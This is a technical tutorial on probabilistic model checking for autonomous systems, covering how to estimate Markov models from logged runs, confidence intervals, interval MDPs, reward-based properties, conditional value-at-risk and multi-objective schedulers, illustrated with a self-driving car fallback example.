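Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, estimated a whole Markov chain by counting. Their learned controller steers a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, around obstacles using laser distance readings. The chain has five states, which record only the level of risk, not the robot's position or speed. In the first, risk is negligible because the nearest obstacle is more than 3 metres away. The next three cover shorter distances, such as 2 to 3 metres and 1 to 2 metres, and the fifth is a crash.

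They mapped every step of the recorded runs to one of these states and counted the transitions. A second chain, with two states, tracks whether the mission is still running. At each step, the mission ends with probability 1/*L*, where *L* is the average mission length in the test data. They combined the two chains in PRISM and defined five properties.

| Property | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Safety | probability of finishing the mission without a crash |
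| Robustness | among runs that reach the highest risk level before a crash, the share that still finish |
| Resilience | expected total deviation from negligible risk in a successful mission, rescaled so that higher is better |
| Detection | expected number of steps before the robot first reaches the highest risk level, rescaled so that sooner is higher |
| Recovery | expected number of steps from the highest risk level back to negligible risk |

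They left recovery out of the experiments because neither PRISM nor Storm could compute it. For the other four, they increased the number of recorded runs to 500 and found that the results changed little beyond 300, so they used 300 from then on. They did not calculate confidence intervals.

Over the first 300 training episodes, all four properties fluctuated and then settled. Early in training, safety was high but few missions succeeded, because the robot avoided crashes without reaching its goal. Training stabilised resilience and detection but did not improve them, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a training objective that includes neither.

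They then took a well-trained policy and increased the sensor noise, using standard deviations between 0.1 and 2.0. Safety and robustness fell, roughly in line with the measured rate of mission success. Detection rose because the robot got into critical situations sooner. Surprisingly, resilience also rose. One explanation they offer is that the missions with the largest deviations now ended in crashes, and the definition of resilience counts only successful missions. Optimising this resilience score alone could therefore favour a controller that crashes more.

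The chain is easy to build and read, but 300 runs may be too few to estimate its rarest transitions. The results can stop changing and still be inaccurate. If none of the runs contained a crash, the estimated crash risk would stay at zero however unsafe the robot was. The states also fit the Markov assumption poorly, because the chain gives a robot 1.5 metres from a wall the same crash risk whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it.

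### What two collisions in 200 uses show

Suppose engineers log 200 uses of the fallback after a delay, and two end in a collision. The estimated collision probability is 0.01, but a safer or more dangerous fallback could easily have produced the same count. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every collision probability *p* that is reasonably compatible with *k* collisions in *n* trials. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the *p* at which *k* or more collisions would have probability 2.5%, and the upper end is the *p* at which *k* or fewer would. At least 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value if the trials are independent and share the same *p*.

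For two collisions in 200 uses, the interval for *p* is 0.0012 to 0.0357. With *p* in place of 0.01, the equations of the delay example are *y* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*x* and *y* = 3*x*, so the risk of a whole trip is *x* = *p*/(2 + *p*). Since *x* increases with *p*, substituting the ends of the interval gives a trip risk between 0.06% and 1.8%.

With no collisions in 200 uses of the fallback, the estimated collision probability is *p* = 0, and a model checker would report that a car using the fallback never crashes. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for *p* runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/200) = 0.0183, so the risk of a crash on a trip could still be 0.9%.

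Many verification tools use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which gives the interval p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where δ is the error probability, here 0.05. The formula is simple, but the interval's width does not depend on p̂, so the interval is very wide for rare events.

| Fallback uses | Collisions | Clopper–Pearson, per use | Hoeffding, per use | Trip risk (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
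| 200 | 0 | 0 to 0.0183 | 0 to 0.096 | 0 to 0.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.0012 to 0.0357 | 0 to 0.106 | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0061 to 0.0154 | 0 to 0.040 | 0.30% to 0.76% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0087 to 0.0115 | 0.0004 to 0.020 | 0.43% to 0.57% |

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares methods for computing confidence intervals and recommends Clopper–Pearson for probabilities near 0 or 1 and the Wilson score interval with continuity correction for probabilities near one half. Without the correction, the more familiar Wilson interval reaches the stated confidence only on average over possible values of the transition probability, so it can fall short for a particular value.

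In this example, the model does not reduce the number of trips needed to estimate the risk. A trip with the fallback contains about 0.5 delays on average, so 200 uses take about 400 trips, and two collisions in 400 trips give almost the same interval for the trip risk without the model. The model helps if a simulator can start in the delayed state, because engineers then don't have to run whole trips to wait for a delay. It also lets them reuse the same counts to evaluate many schedulers.

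### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior distribution over *p*, which expresses what the engineers believe before seeing the data. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, *k* collisions in *n* uses lead to a Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) distribution, whose mean is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The prior therefore acts like *a* earlier collisions in *a* + *b* earlier uses. With a uniform prior, *a* = *b* = 1, two collisions in 200 uses give an estimate of 3/202, or 0.015. No collisions give 1/202, or 0.005, so the transition stays in the model. If the engineers instead use a prior equivalent to one collision in 1,000 simulated uses, the same two collisions give 3/1,200, or 0.0025. The two estimates differ by a factor of about six, and the engineers cannot tell from the 200 uses which prior is right. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals for this reason, though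 they accept them where a prior is known.

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, update a range instead of a distribution. They start with a range from *l* to *u* and a strength *m*, the number of observations that the range is worth. After *k* events in *n* trials, the new range is

*l*′ = (*ml* + *k*)/(*m* + *n*) and *u*′ = (*mu* + *k*)/(*m* + *n*).

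The strength is also a range, 5 to 10 in the experiments. The method uses the larger value when the data agree with the old range and the smaller one when they conflict, so conflicting data move the range further. Starting from a range of 0.0001 to 0.9999, two collisions in 200 uses give a new range of 0.0095 to 0.057. The lower end is very close to the observed frequency of 0.01, so the range excludes a true value of 0.005, which could plausibly produce two collisions in 200 uses.

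*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that a model learned this way may not include the true MDP. Its experiments use a simplified version with a strength of zero, so both formulas reduce to *k*/*n* and the range shrinks to a single point after the first update.

The method's advantage is speed. On standard test problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and a slippery grid, it was the first of four methods to find an optimal scheduler. It can also adapt when the system changes. Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities of one problem after 100 to 100,000 runs. With a cap on the strength, only their method found the optimal scheduler both before and after the swap. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because a statistical guarantee has no meaning once the distribution has changed. For the same reason, a guarantee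 based on counts that engineers collected before retraining a network has no meaning afterward.

### Interval MDPs and robust value iteration

Interval MDPs, which Bacci and Parker used for networks that choose actions at random, can also represent sampling error if the range for each transition is a confidence interval for its probability. An interval MDP represents the set of all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within the ranges and add up to 1 for each choice. If the true system is in this set, its risk under any scheduler lies between the lowest and highest risks under that scheduler across the set.

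To find the scheduler with the lowest guaranteed risk, robust value iteration adds a worst-case step to the Bellman equation:

*x*(*s*) = min over choices *a* of max over **P** in the ranges of Σ **P**(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′).

The minimum is over the designer's choices, and the maximum is over the unknown probabilities. There are infinitely many distributions within the ranges, but the worst one is easy to find:

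1. Give every next state the lower end of its range.
2. Sort the next states by their current risk, highest first.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to the upper end of its range, until the total is 1.

Suppose the data for the normal state give the probability ranges below, and the risk in the current iteration is 0.05 for delayed and 0.02 for normal. The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves a probability of 0.25 to distribute.

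| Next state | Range | Current risk | Added to lower end | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delayed | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| normal | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| finished | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The new value for normal is 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.0225. With the original probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, it would be 0.019.

If the fallback's collision probability ranges from 0.0012 to 0.0357, repeating this step in every state gives a worst-case trip risk of 5.1%. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a best case of 0.02%. The upper bound was 1.8% when only the fallback's probability was uncertain, and it nearly triples when the frequencies of delays and trip endings are also uncertain.

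The engineers can still use the data to make the design decision. Suppose they also log 200 delays in which they keep the learned controller, and 20 end in a collision. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.062 to 0.150, entirely above the fallback's interval. The fallback is therefore safer after a delay for any probabilities within the ranges, even though its trip risk is uncertain by a factor of about 250.

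In experiments by Suilen and colleagues, schedulers computed from point estimates of the transition probabilities often performed worse on the true MDP than the estimated model predicted. Schedulers computed from interval models usually performed at least as well as predicted.

### Sharing the confidence among many estimates

If each range in a model has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses is higher. The standard remedy is to use the union bound. If the model has *m* ranges and each is wrong with probability at most δ/*m*, they are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

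The delay example has seven transitions with unknown probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that a choice with two possible outcomes needs only one range, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. This leaves five ranges, three for the normal state and one for each choice in the delayed state. Each range must then have 99% confidence to give 95% confidence overall, which widens the fallback's range from 0.0012–0.0357 to 0.0005–0.0455.

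Sharing the error among many ranges requires fairly little extra sampling. For a Hoeffding interval of fixed width, the number of samples grows with ln(2*m*/δ), so going from one range to 1,000 multiplies the samples needed at each choice by only 2.9. Having to sample every choice in every state separately adds more to the total.

Meggendorfer and colleagues need fewer samples because they don't estimate transition probabilities that cannot affect the answer, such as those in states from which reaching the target is certain or impossible. They also merge chains of states into single steps. For comparison, they ran the standard method, which uses Hoeffding intervals and divides the allowed error probability equally among all transitions, on a fixed set of samples. They then measured how many samples their own method needed to produce an interval at least as narrow.

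| Benchmark | Interval width | Samples, standard method | Samples, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, network address assignment | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 |
| FireWire with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 |
| Pacman | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 |
| Randomised consensus | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 |
| Wireless LAN with deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |

These intervals are wide for safety work. In the last row, nearly 2.5 million samples gave a range that covers 91% of all possible answers.

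### Collecting data until the answer is precise enough

Results of this kind are called probably approximately correct (PAC) because they are within a stated distance of the true value with a stated confidence. Ashok and colleagues gave the first practical PAC algorithm for reachability without a time limit in MDPs. It alternates between sampling runs and computing bounds, and stops when the bounds are close enough.

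The method uses only lower bounds on the transition probabilities, obtained by subtracting a Hoeffding margin from each observed frequency. It counts the remaining probability as certain success when computing the upper bound on success, and as certain failure when computing the lower bound. In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. After five samples, one to the target and four to the dead end, the margin at 90% confidence is 0.48. The probability of reaching the dead end is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on success is 0.68. After 500 samples, the bounds on success are about 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier algorithm would have needed over a billion steps before its first update.

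They also measured how much it helps to know how many next states each choice has. The table shows the interval widths after 30 minutes of computing.

| Benchmark | States | Number of next states known | Only *p*min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| Randomised consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| CSMA, a network protocol | 1,038 | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

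These widths are probably too narrow. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that the original code did not divide the confidence correctly.

They also found a more general error in the field. Most earlier algorithms reused the full confidence level in every round of sampling, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Suppose engineers log fallback uses, compute a 95% interval after each batch and stop as soon as its upper end is below 2%. Each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, but every batch adds another chance of error, and the engineers stop only when the data look favourable. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for the usual intervals at small enough error levels, there are true values of *p* for which some interval is certain to be wrong if the checks go on for ever.

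One remedy is to share the error among the checks as well as the transitions. Ashok and colleagues allow an error of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to δ. But if the checks are evenly spaced, the allowed error shrinks so fast that the intervals never narrow to zero. Allowing 6δ/(π²*i*²) in round *i* also adds up to δ and avoids this problem.

A confidence sequence is a more efficient remedy. It gives an interval after each sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value. The engineers can therefore stop sampling at any time. The method is more efficient because it uses the overlap in data between successive intervals instead of treating each check as a new experiment. Kueffner and colleagues also introduce a test that bounds the sum Σ **P**(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′) directly, without a separate range for each probability.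 On average over their benchmarks, this test needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each benchmark, while a corrected version of the 2019 algorithm needed 50 times as many.

### Finding the probabilities that matter most

When data are expensive, engineers need to know which estimate to improve first. Parametric model checking keeps unknown probabilities as symbols and computes the result as a formula. In the delay example, let *d* be the probability of a delay, *f* the probability of finishing and *p* the collision probability per delay. Then the trip risk is

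*x* = *dp* / (*f* + *dp*),

which equals 1/201 for *d* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.01. PRISM and Storm can compute such formulas by eliminating states one at a time. An engineer can then insert new estimates without solving the model again.

Derivative-based sensitivity analysis computes only the slope of the result at the current estimates. Here, ∂*x*/∂*p* is 0.495 and ∂*x*/∂*d* is 0.0495. A 10% increase in either *p* or *d* raises the trip risk by about 10%, because the derivative for the collision probability *p* is ten times as large but *p* itself is ten times smaller. Which one to measure further therefore depends on how uncertain each estimate is. With two collisions in 200 uses, the true *p* could be 3.6 times the estimate, so more data on the fallback would probably help most.

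The slope is accurate only for small changes in *p*. The standard error of *p* is 0.007, which with the slope gives a 95% range for the trip risk of −0.2% to 1.2%. The lower end is impossible because a probability can't be negative, and the upper end is well below the 1.8% from the exact formula. But computing the slope takes only about as much work as solving the chain once more, even for a large model, while the exact formula can become enormous as states and symbols are added, and each scheduler has its own formula.

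A formula can also be more precise than an interval MDP when one unknown appears in several places. Suppose a failure occurs only if a sensor stays silent on one check and fires on the next, and the probability *q* that it fires is unknown but between 0.2 and 0.8. The formula *q*(1 − *q*) never exceeds 0.25. An interval MDP can use a different value of *q* for each check, and taking 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second gives a failure probability of 0.64.

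A simpler check is to change the estimates by a fixed percentage and recompute. Su and colleagues do this for their driving switch, changing its 20 estimated probabilities by 15%. If a rare event occurs *k* times in the data, the 95% sampling error is about 1.96/√*k* of its estimated probability, so a 15% change covers that error only if the event occurs at least about 170 times.

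## What a total reward can and cannot express

So far, the model of the car gives only the probability of a collision. To add up what the fallback costs in speed or comfort, an engineer attaches a number ρ(*s*, *a*) to each choice *a* in each state *s*. The number is known as a reward even when it stands for a cost. A run through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … with choices *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … collects the sum of its rewards, and the total reward of a scheduler σ is the expected value of that sum:

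R(σ) = E_σ[ρ(*s*₀, *a*₀) + ρ(*s*₁, *a*₁) + ρ(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …].

The Bellman equations need only one extra term, the reward for the current step. Suppose each use of the fallback earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the system always uses the fallback, the expected number of future uses is *x* from normal and *y* from delayed, where *x* = 0.7*x* + 0.1*y* and *y* = 1 + 0.99*x*. This gives *x* = 100/201, or about 0.498, which is the average number of delays per trip given earlier.

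In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the expected total reward as Σ ρ(*s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*, *a*), where *v*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times a run makes choice *a* in state *s*. With the fallback, a trip has on average 4.98 normal steps and 0.498 delayed ones, and these two numbers determine every expected total reward on the model. How the visits are spread over different trips makes no difference. This makes total rewards easy to compute, but it also means they can hide rare, severe outcomes.

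### When the sum is finite

Formally, a run never ends, so its total reward can be infinite. The sum diverges if a run can stay in a loop forever and keep collecting reward there. The car's loop between normal and delayed does not cause this, because every normal step has a 0.2 chance of finishing the trip, so the average number of visits is finite. An end component is a set of states and choices that the system can stay within forever, moving between any of its states. Forejt and colleagues prove that the maximum total reward is infinite exactly when a run can reach a positive reward inside an end component.

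The delay model has two end components, finished and collision, each with a loop in which nothing happens. If every step earns a reward of 1 to measure trip length, the total is infinite because the loops keep adding reward after the trip ends. Setting the reward to zero in the two final states gives the correct length of 5.47 steps.

In the PRISM user forum post *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, Sarwar (2024) asked why the number of lane changes in a vehicle model came out as infinite. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that some scheduler must be changing lanes infinitely often within a loop.

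Even a very unlikely loop can make the expected total reward infinite. Suppose a scheduler enters a rewarding loop with probability 0.001 and otherwise collects nothing. Its expected total is infinite, although 99.9% of its runs earn zero. A system that almost never earns any reward would then meet a requirement for a high expected total. A reward that the designer wants to minimise causes less trouble, because a scheduler with an infinite total is worse than any scheduler with a finite one. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore require finiteness only for rewards with a lower bound to meet.

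There are two common ways to make a total finite. One is to send every run to an absorbing state, which has no way out and no reward. This adds a single state, but the model must reach it with probability 1 or stop collecting reward some other way. The other is to count steps and stop at a cap. The state must then include the count, so a cap of *n* steps can multiply the number of states by *n* + 1. In Su and colleagues' switch model, raising the cap from 20 to 40 steps increased the number of states from 19,317 to 76,937. A counter alone would roughly double the number, so another part of the model presumably grows with the cap too. If the cap is only there to limit the sum, value iteration can run for exactly *n* rounds instead of using a counter.

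If rewards can be both positive and negative, the total may not exist. For example, the running sum of a loop that alternately earns +1 and −1 never converges. When Sarwar wanted to use negative rewards for acceleration, Parker advised modelling acceleration as a positive cost and minimising it.

### Four requirements written as sums

The most direct use of a total reward is to express an expected cost. Su and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step with the learned controller and 2 to each step with the fallback. In the delay example, the expected cost of a trip is 5.97 if the system always uses the fallback and 5.24 if it always uses the learned controller. This is partly because the learned controller crashes more often, which ends trips early. Its expected cost would still be 0.23 lower if both controllers had the same cost per step. A cost that stops accumulating at a collision therefore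 needs a penalty for the collision or a separate limit on the probability of a collision.

The total reward equals the probability of an event if only the event's first occurrence earns 1. A collision can happen only once, so the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision. Delays can happen repeatedly, so a reward of 1 for every delay gives 0.498 with the fallback, although the probability of at least one delay is only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. Computing that probability requires a flag that records whether a delay has occurred, so that only the first delay earns the reward. Each flag can double the number of states, so flags for *n* events can multiply it by 2ⁿ. PRISM's manual suggests adding such a flag as a small separate module, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

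A total reward can express the share of time spent in a bad state if each bad step earns 1/*n* in a run of *n* steps. Su and colleagues describe their lane-departure figure as a probability, but their code assigns 1/40 to each step off the lane in a drive of 40 steps. The figure is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen step is off the lane, which can be much lower than the probability that a drive ever leaves it. The encoding also requires every run to have the same fixed length. If a car crashes at step 10 after five steps off the lane, it scores 5/40, even though it was off the lane for half of its drive.

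A total reward can also express the percentile rank of a continuous quantity. Time to collision is the number of seconds until a car would hit the one ahead if both kept their current speeds. If every step with a time to collision of at most 10 seconds earns 1/*n*, the total reward is the percentile rank of 10 seconds. A total of 0.03 means that 3% of steps are at or below 10 seconds. Repeating this for several values approximates the whole distribution, but each value needs its own reward and estimated probabilities. To find the 10th percentile, an engineer has to try different values until the rank is 0.1. Because the ranks are fractions of steps, they do not show whether the close calls are concentrated in a few drives or spread over many.

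### Discounted, average and target-based rewards

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted return, in which a reward at step *t* is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward at step 300 counts for about 5% of its value. Suppose one controller crashes immediately in 1% of runs, another crashes at step 300 in 10% of runs, and every crash carries the same penalty. The expected discounted loss is 0.01 penalties for the first controller and about 0.005 for the second, so maximising the discounted return would favour the controller that crashes ten times as often. The total reward counts every crash in full, which makes the expected losses 0.01 and 0.1 penalties.

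Discounting keeps the sum finite without a cap. It has the same effect on the expected sum as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to runs of 100 steps on average. This is appropriate if the system does stop at random in this way, but otherwise the discounted sum is not the system's expected total reward.

A long-run average divides the total reward by the number of steps and lets that number grow without limit. It suits measures such as the average power consumption of a machine that runs indefinitely. Anything that happens only finitely often contributes nothing, including a collision that ends the run. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) presents a method that handles both kinds of reward in one query, with a prototype built on Storm.

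Another option is to accumulate reward only until the system reaches a target. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the accumulated reward as infinite if there is any chance that the system never reaches it. The table compares the definitions for a car that always uses the fallback, with a reward of 1 in the delayed state.

| Quantity | PRISM notation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | `R=? [ C ]` | 0.498 |
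| First ten steps only | `R=? [ C<=10 ]` | 0.415 |
| Discounted at 0.99 | `R=? [ C{discount=0.99} ]` | 0.471 |
| Long-run average | `R=? [ S ]` | 0 |
| Until the trip finishes | `R=? [ F s=2 ]` | infinite |
| Until it finishes or ends in a collision | `R=? [ F s>=2 ]` | 0.498 |

The value for "until the trip finishes" is infinite because one trip in 201 ends in a collision and never finishes, even though the average number of fallback uses is below one half.

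If the scheduler is not fixed, the user asks for a minimum or maximum instead. The following lines add two rewards to the delay model:

```
rewards "fallback_uses"
  [fallback] true : 1;
endrewards

rewards "steps"
  []         s=0  : 1;
  [keep]     true : 1;
  [fallback] true : 1;
endrewards
```

`R{"fallback_uses"}max=? [ C ]` then evaluates to 100/201, and the minimum is 0. Storm uses the same form for named rewards. The empty brackets match only transitions without a label, so the second reward needs all three lines to count both normal and delayed steps.

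PRISM requires non-negative rewards for every quantity in the table, and it computes long-run averages only for Markov chains, not for MDPs. According to PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties*, queries that combine several requirements need rewards attached to transitions rather than states, and they can use total rewards, with or without a step limit, but not rewards that stop at a target. An engineer who wants to total a reward only until arrival therefore has to set it to zero after arrival.

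### What a 2% average can hide

Suppose a car spends an average of 0.8 steps off the lane per 40-step drive, or 2% of its steps. If each step is off the lane independently with probability 0.02, about 55% of drives (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) leave the lane, and most departures last only a step or two. But the average is the same if one drive in 50 is off the lane throughout and the others never leave it.

The average would also be 2% if 80% of drives had exactly one step off the lane, so the average alone shows only that between 2% and 80% of drives leave the lane. The two cases need different remedies, perhaps smoother steering in one and a search for a specific fault in the other.

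Adding a flag for the first departure distinguishes the two cases, since the total reward becomes 0.55 in one and 0.02 in the other. This works only if the model represents how long departures last. Su and colleagues' model draws a new lane status at every step, with a probability that depends on the current configuration. If that probability were 2% throughout, the model would have the correct average but would predict that 55% of drives leave the lane, even if the real departures all occurred in one drive out of 50. To get the number of affected drives right, the model would need to carry the lane status from one step to the next and use separate probabilities for leaving the lane and returning to it.

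### Quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

*Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) notes that an expected value can misrepresent a distribution that is widely spread or skewed, or that has several peaks. It instead checks requirements on the distribution itself, such as that the reward exceeds *r* with probability at least *c*. For a total that should stay low, the requirement might be that at least 95% of drives have no more than two steps off the lane.

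A quantile, or value-at-risk, is the threshold that a given share of runs stays within. It ignores how bad the remaining runs are. Conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. The two measures can rank systems differently, as they do for the two cars with the same 2% average.

| | Independent departures | One drive in 50 off throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of steps off the lane | 2% | 2% |
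| Drives that leave the lane | 55% | 2% |
| 95th percentile of steps off the lane per drive | 2 | 0 |
| Average steps off the lane in the worst 5% of drives | 3.1 | 16 |

The second car is better when judged by the 95th percentile, because its bad drives make up less than 5% of the total. It is about five times worse by conditional value-at-risk. Its value of 16 is the average over its worst 5% of drives, made up of the 2% with 40 steps off the lane and another 3% with none.

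These measures take more computation because the expected visit counts don't contain enough information. The state has to record how much reward the run has collected so far. A counter that stops at three is enough to check how many drives have three or more steps off the lane, and it at most quadruples the number of states. For the full distribution over 40 steps, the counter needs 41 values. If the reward is energy in joules or a cost with many decimal places, there can be far too many possible sums to store.

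Once the state includes the sum so far, a model checker can compute the expected value of any function of the final sum by paying it as a single reward at the end. This also gives a way to minimise conditional value-at-risk. If *X* is the number of steps off the lane, its average over the worst 5% of drives is

min over *v* of *v* + E[max(0, *X* − *v*)]/0.05.

For each value of *v* from 0 to 40, the tool finds the scheduler with the lowest expected excess over *v*, then takes the smallest result as the answer. It therefore solves 41 total-reward problems on a model up to 41 times larger than the original, whereas finding a minimum average means solving one problem on the original model.

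The resulting scheduler may also be more complicated. For a single expected reward up to a target, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) notes that a memoryless deterministic scheduler is sufficient. With a quantile or conditional value-at-risk, the best choice can depend on the reward accumulated so far. For example, a car that has already left the lane twice may have to drive more cautiously than one in the same situation that has not.

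Without a step cap, the sum can grow without limit, and a finite counter may not be enough to track it. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that earlier work on conditional value-at-risk in MDPs covered long-run averages and rewards received once on reaching a final state. Accumulated rewards are harder, and *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that, when rewards can have either sign, checking a threshold on their conditional value-at-risk is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. The Positivity problem is to decide whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, such as the Fibonacci numbers, ever becomes negative, and no general algorithm for it was known when the paper appeared.

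An engineer can often avoid these drawbacks by keeping the expected share of time off the lane as one objective and adding a second total reward for an event that the average doesn't show, such as a drive with three or more steps off the lane. A scheduler then has to keep both totals low.

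## Which combinations of total rewards are achievable

In the delay example, an engineer cannot minimise both collisions and fallback uses. Each scheduler corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the total rewards, here the collision probability and the average number of fallback uses per trip. Always keeping the learned controller gives (1/21, 0), or about (0.048, 0), and always using the fallback gives (1/201, 100/201), or about (0.005, 0.498). Suppose the car must have a collision probability of at most 3% and use the fallback at most 0.25 times per trip on average. The first scheduler breaks the collision limit, and the second breaks the fallback limit. The achievable set contains the points of all possible schedulers, so another scheduler can meet both limits only if this set contains a point that satisfies them.

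### Why the achievable set is a convex polytope

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which a controller makes a single decision. It picks one of three actions, each with some probability of reaching each of two targets.

| Action | Reaches target 1 | Reaches target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| *a*₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
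| *a*₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the controller has to reach target 1 with probability at least 0.55 and target 2 with probability at least 0.25. No single action meets both requirements. Action *a*₁ falls short on target 2 and *a*₃ on target 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss succeeds, because their probabilities average to exactly 0.55 and 0.25. With a single objective, randomizing never helps, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged.

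Quatmann and Katoen use the same coin toss to prove the general case. If two schedulers achieve the points **p** and **q**, then choosing **p**'s scheduler with probability *w* at the start of the run, and **q**'s otherwise, achieves *w***p** + (1 − *w*)**q**. Every point on the line segment between any two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable points is convex.

The set also has finitely many corners, so it is a convex polytope, such as a polygon if there are two objectives. If each total reward *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, the weighted sum of the totals is itself a total reward, with reward Σ *w*ᵢρᵢ(*s*, *a*) at each step, so some memoryless deterministic scheduler maximises it. A finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic schedulers, so the convex hull of their points is a polytope. If any scheduler's point lay outside this polytope, some choice of weights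 would give that point a higher weighted sum than every memoryless deterministic scheduler, which is impossible. The achievable set is a triangle in the three-action example and a line segment in the delay example.

A point is Pareto optimal if no scheduler can improve one total without making another worse, and the Pareto curve consists of all such points. In the three-action example, it runs from (0.6, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8). The straight line between the endpoints is also achievable, but mixtures that include *a*₃ do better on both targets. In many papers, including those by Etessami and colleagues and by Quatmann and Katoen, every point that is worse than an achievable one also counts as achievable. This enlarges the achievable set but leaves the Pareto curve unchanged.

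The argument requires finite totals. Even a tiny probability of entering a loop that keeps earning reward makes the expected total infinite, so an objective with such a loop doesn't have to be traded off against the others. Quatmann and Katoen show that this objective doesn't affect which values of the other objectives are achievable, except possibly at points on the boundary of the achievable set.

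### One toss per trip or one at every delay

In the delay example, the points of all schedulers satisfy

collision probability = 1/21 − (3/35) × fallback uses.

The factor 3/35 is the drop in risk at each delay, 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, multiplied by 20/21 to account for the chance that a car that avoids a collision crashes later. The table shows six schedulers on this line.

| Scheduler | Collision probability | Fallback uses per trip |
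|---|---|---|
| Always keep the learned controller | 0.0476 | 0 |
| Keep at the first delay, then fall back | 0.0348 | 0.149 |
| Fair coin at every delay | 0.0268 | 0.243 |
| Fair coin once per trip | 0.0263 | 0.249 |
| Fall back at the first delay, then keep | 0.0190 | 0.333 |
| Always fall back | 0.0050 | 0.498 |

Both coin schedulers stay within the limits of 3% and 0.25 uses. Their totals differ slightly because cars that use the fallback survive longer and encounter more delays. With one toss per trip, the fallback handles 51.1% of delays instead of 50%. Tossing a coin at every delay, with a 51.1% chance of choosing the fallback, gives exactly the same two totals as tossing a fair coin once per trip.

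The schedulers, however, distribute risk differently among passengers. With a toss at every delay, each trip starts with a risk of 2.7%. If the scheduler tosses only once per trip, half the passengers travel with a risk of 4.8% and the other half with 0.5%. A model checker would confirm that this second scheduler meets the 3% limit, because the limit applies to the average over the toss. An engineer who wants no passenger to set off with a risk above 3% cannot accept it.

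The difference is larger if the manufacturer tosses the coin once for each car. Over ten trips, a car that always keeps the learned controller has a 39% chance of a collision, compared with 5% for a car that always uses the fallback. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues give one reason to avoid randomised schedulers in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019), which is that all copies of a product should have the same design. They add that random choices are unpopular in medicine and make faults harder to reproduce and debug.

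A scheduler can sometimes use memory instead of a coin flip. Suppose the car counts its normal steps since the last delay, or since the start of the trip if there has been none. If the next delay comes after one or two normal steps, the car uses the fallback, and if it comes after three or more, the car keeps the learned controller. In this model, 51% of delays come after one or two normal steps, so the totals are 0.0263 and 0.248, within both limits. Every car then follows the same rule, and an investigator can reconstruct each decision from the log. On a real road, however, delays that come close together might be more dangerous than others, and then the rule would not be equivalent to a coin flip. Delgrange and colleagues note that replacing randomness may also require an arbitrarily large memory.

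### Achievability, numerical and Pareto queries

In their 2012 paper on Pareto curves, Forejt and colleagues define three standard queries:

- An achievability query is the question whether one scheduler can meet several thresholds at once. In the delay example, the answer is yes for a collision probability of at most 0.03 with at most 0.25 fallback uses, and no if the second limit is 0.20.
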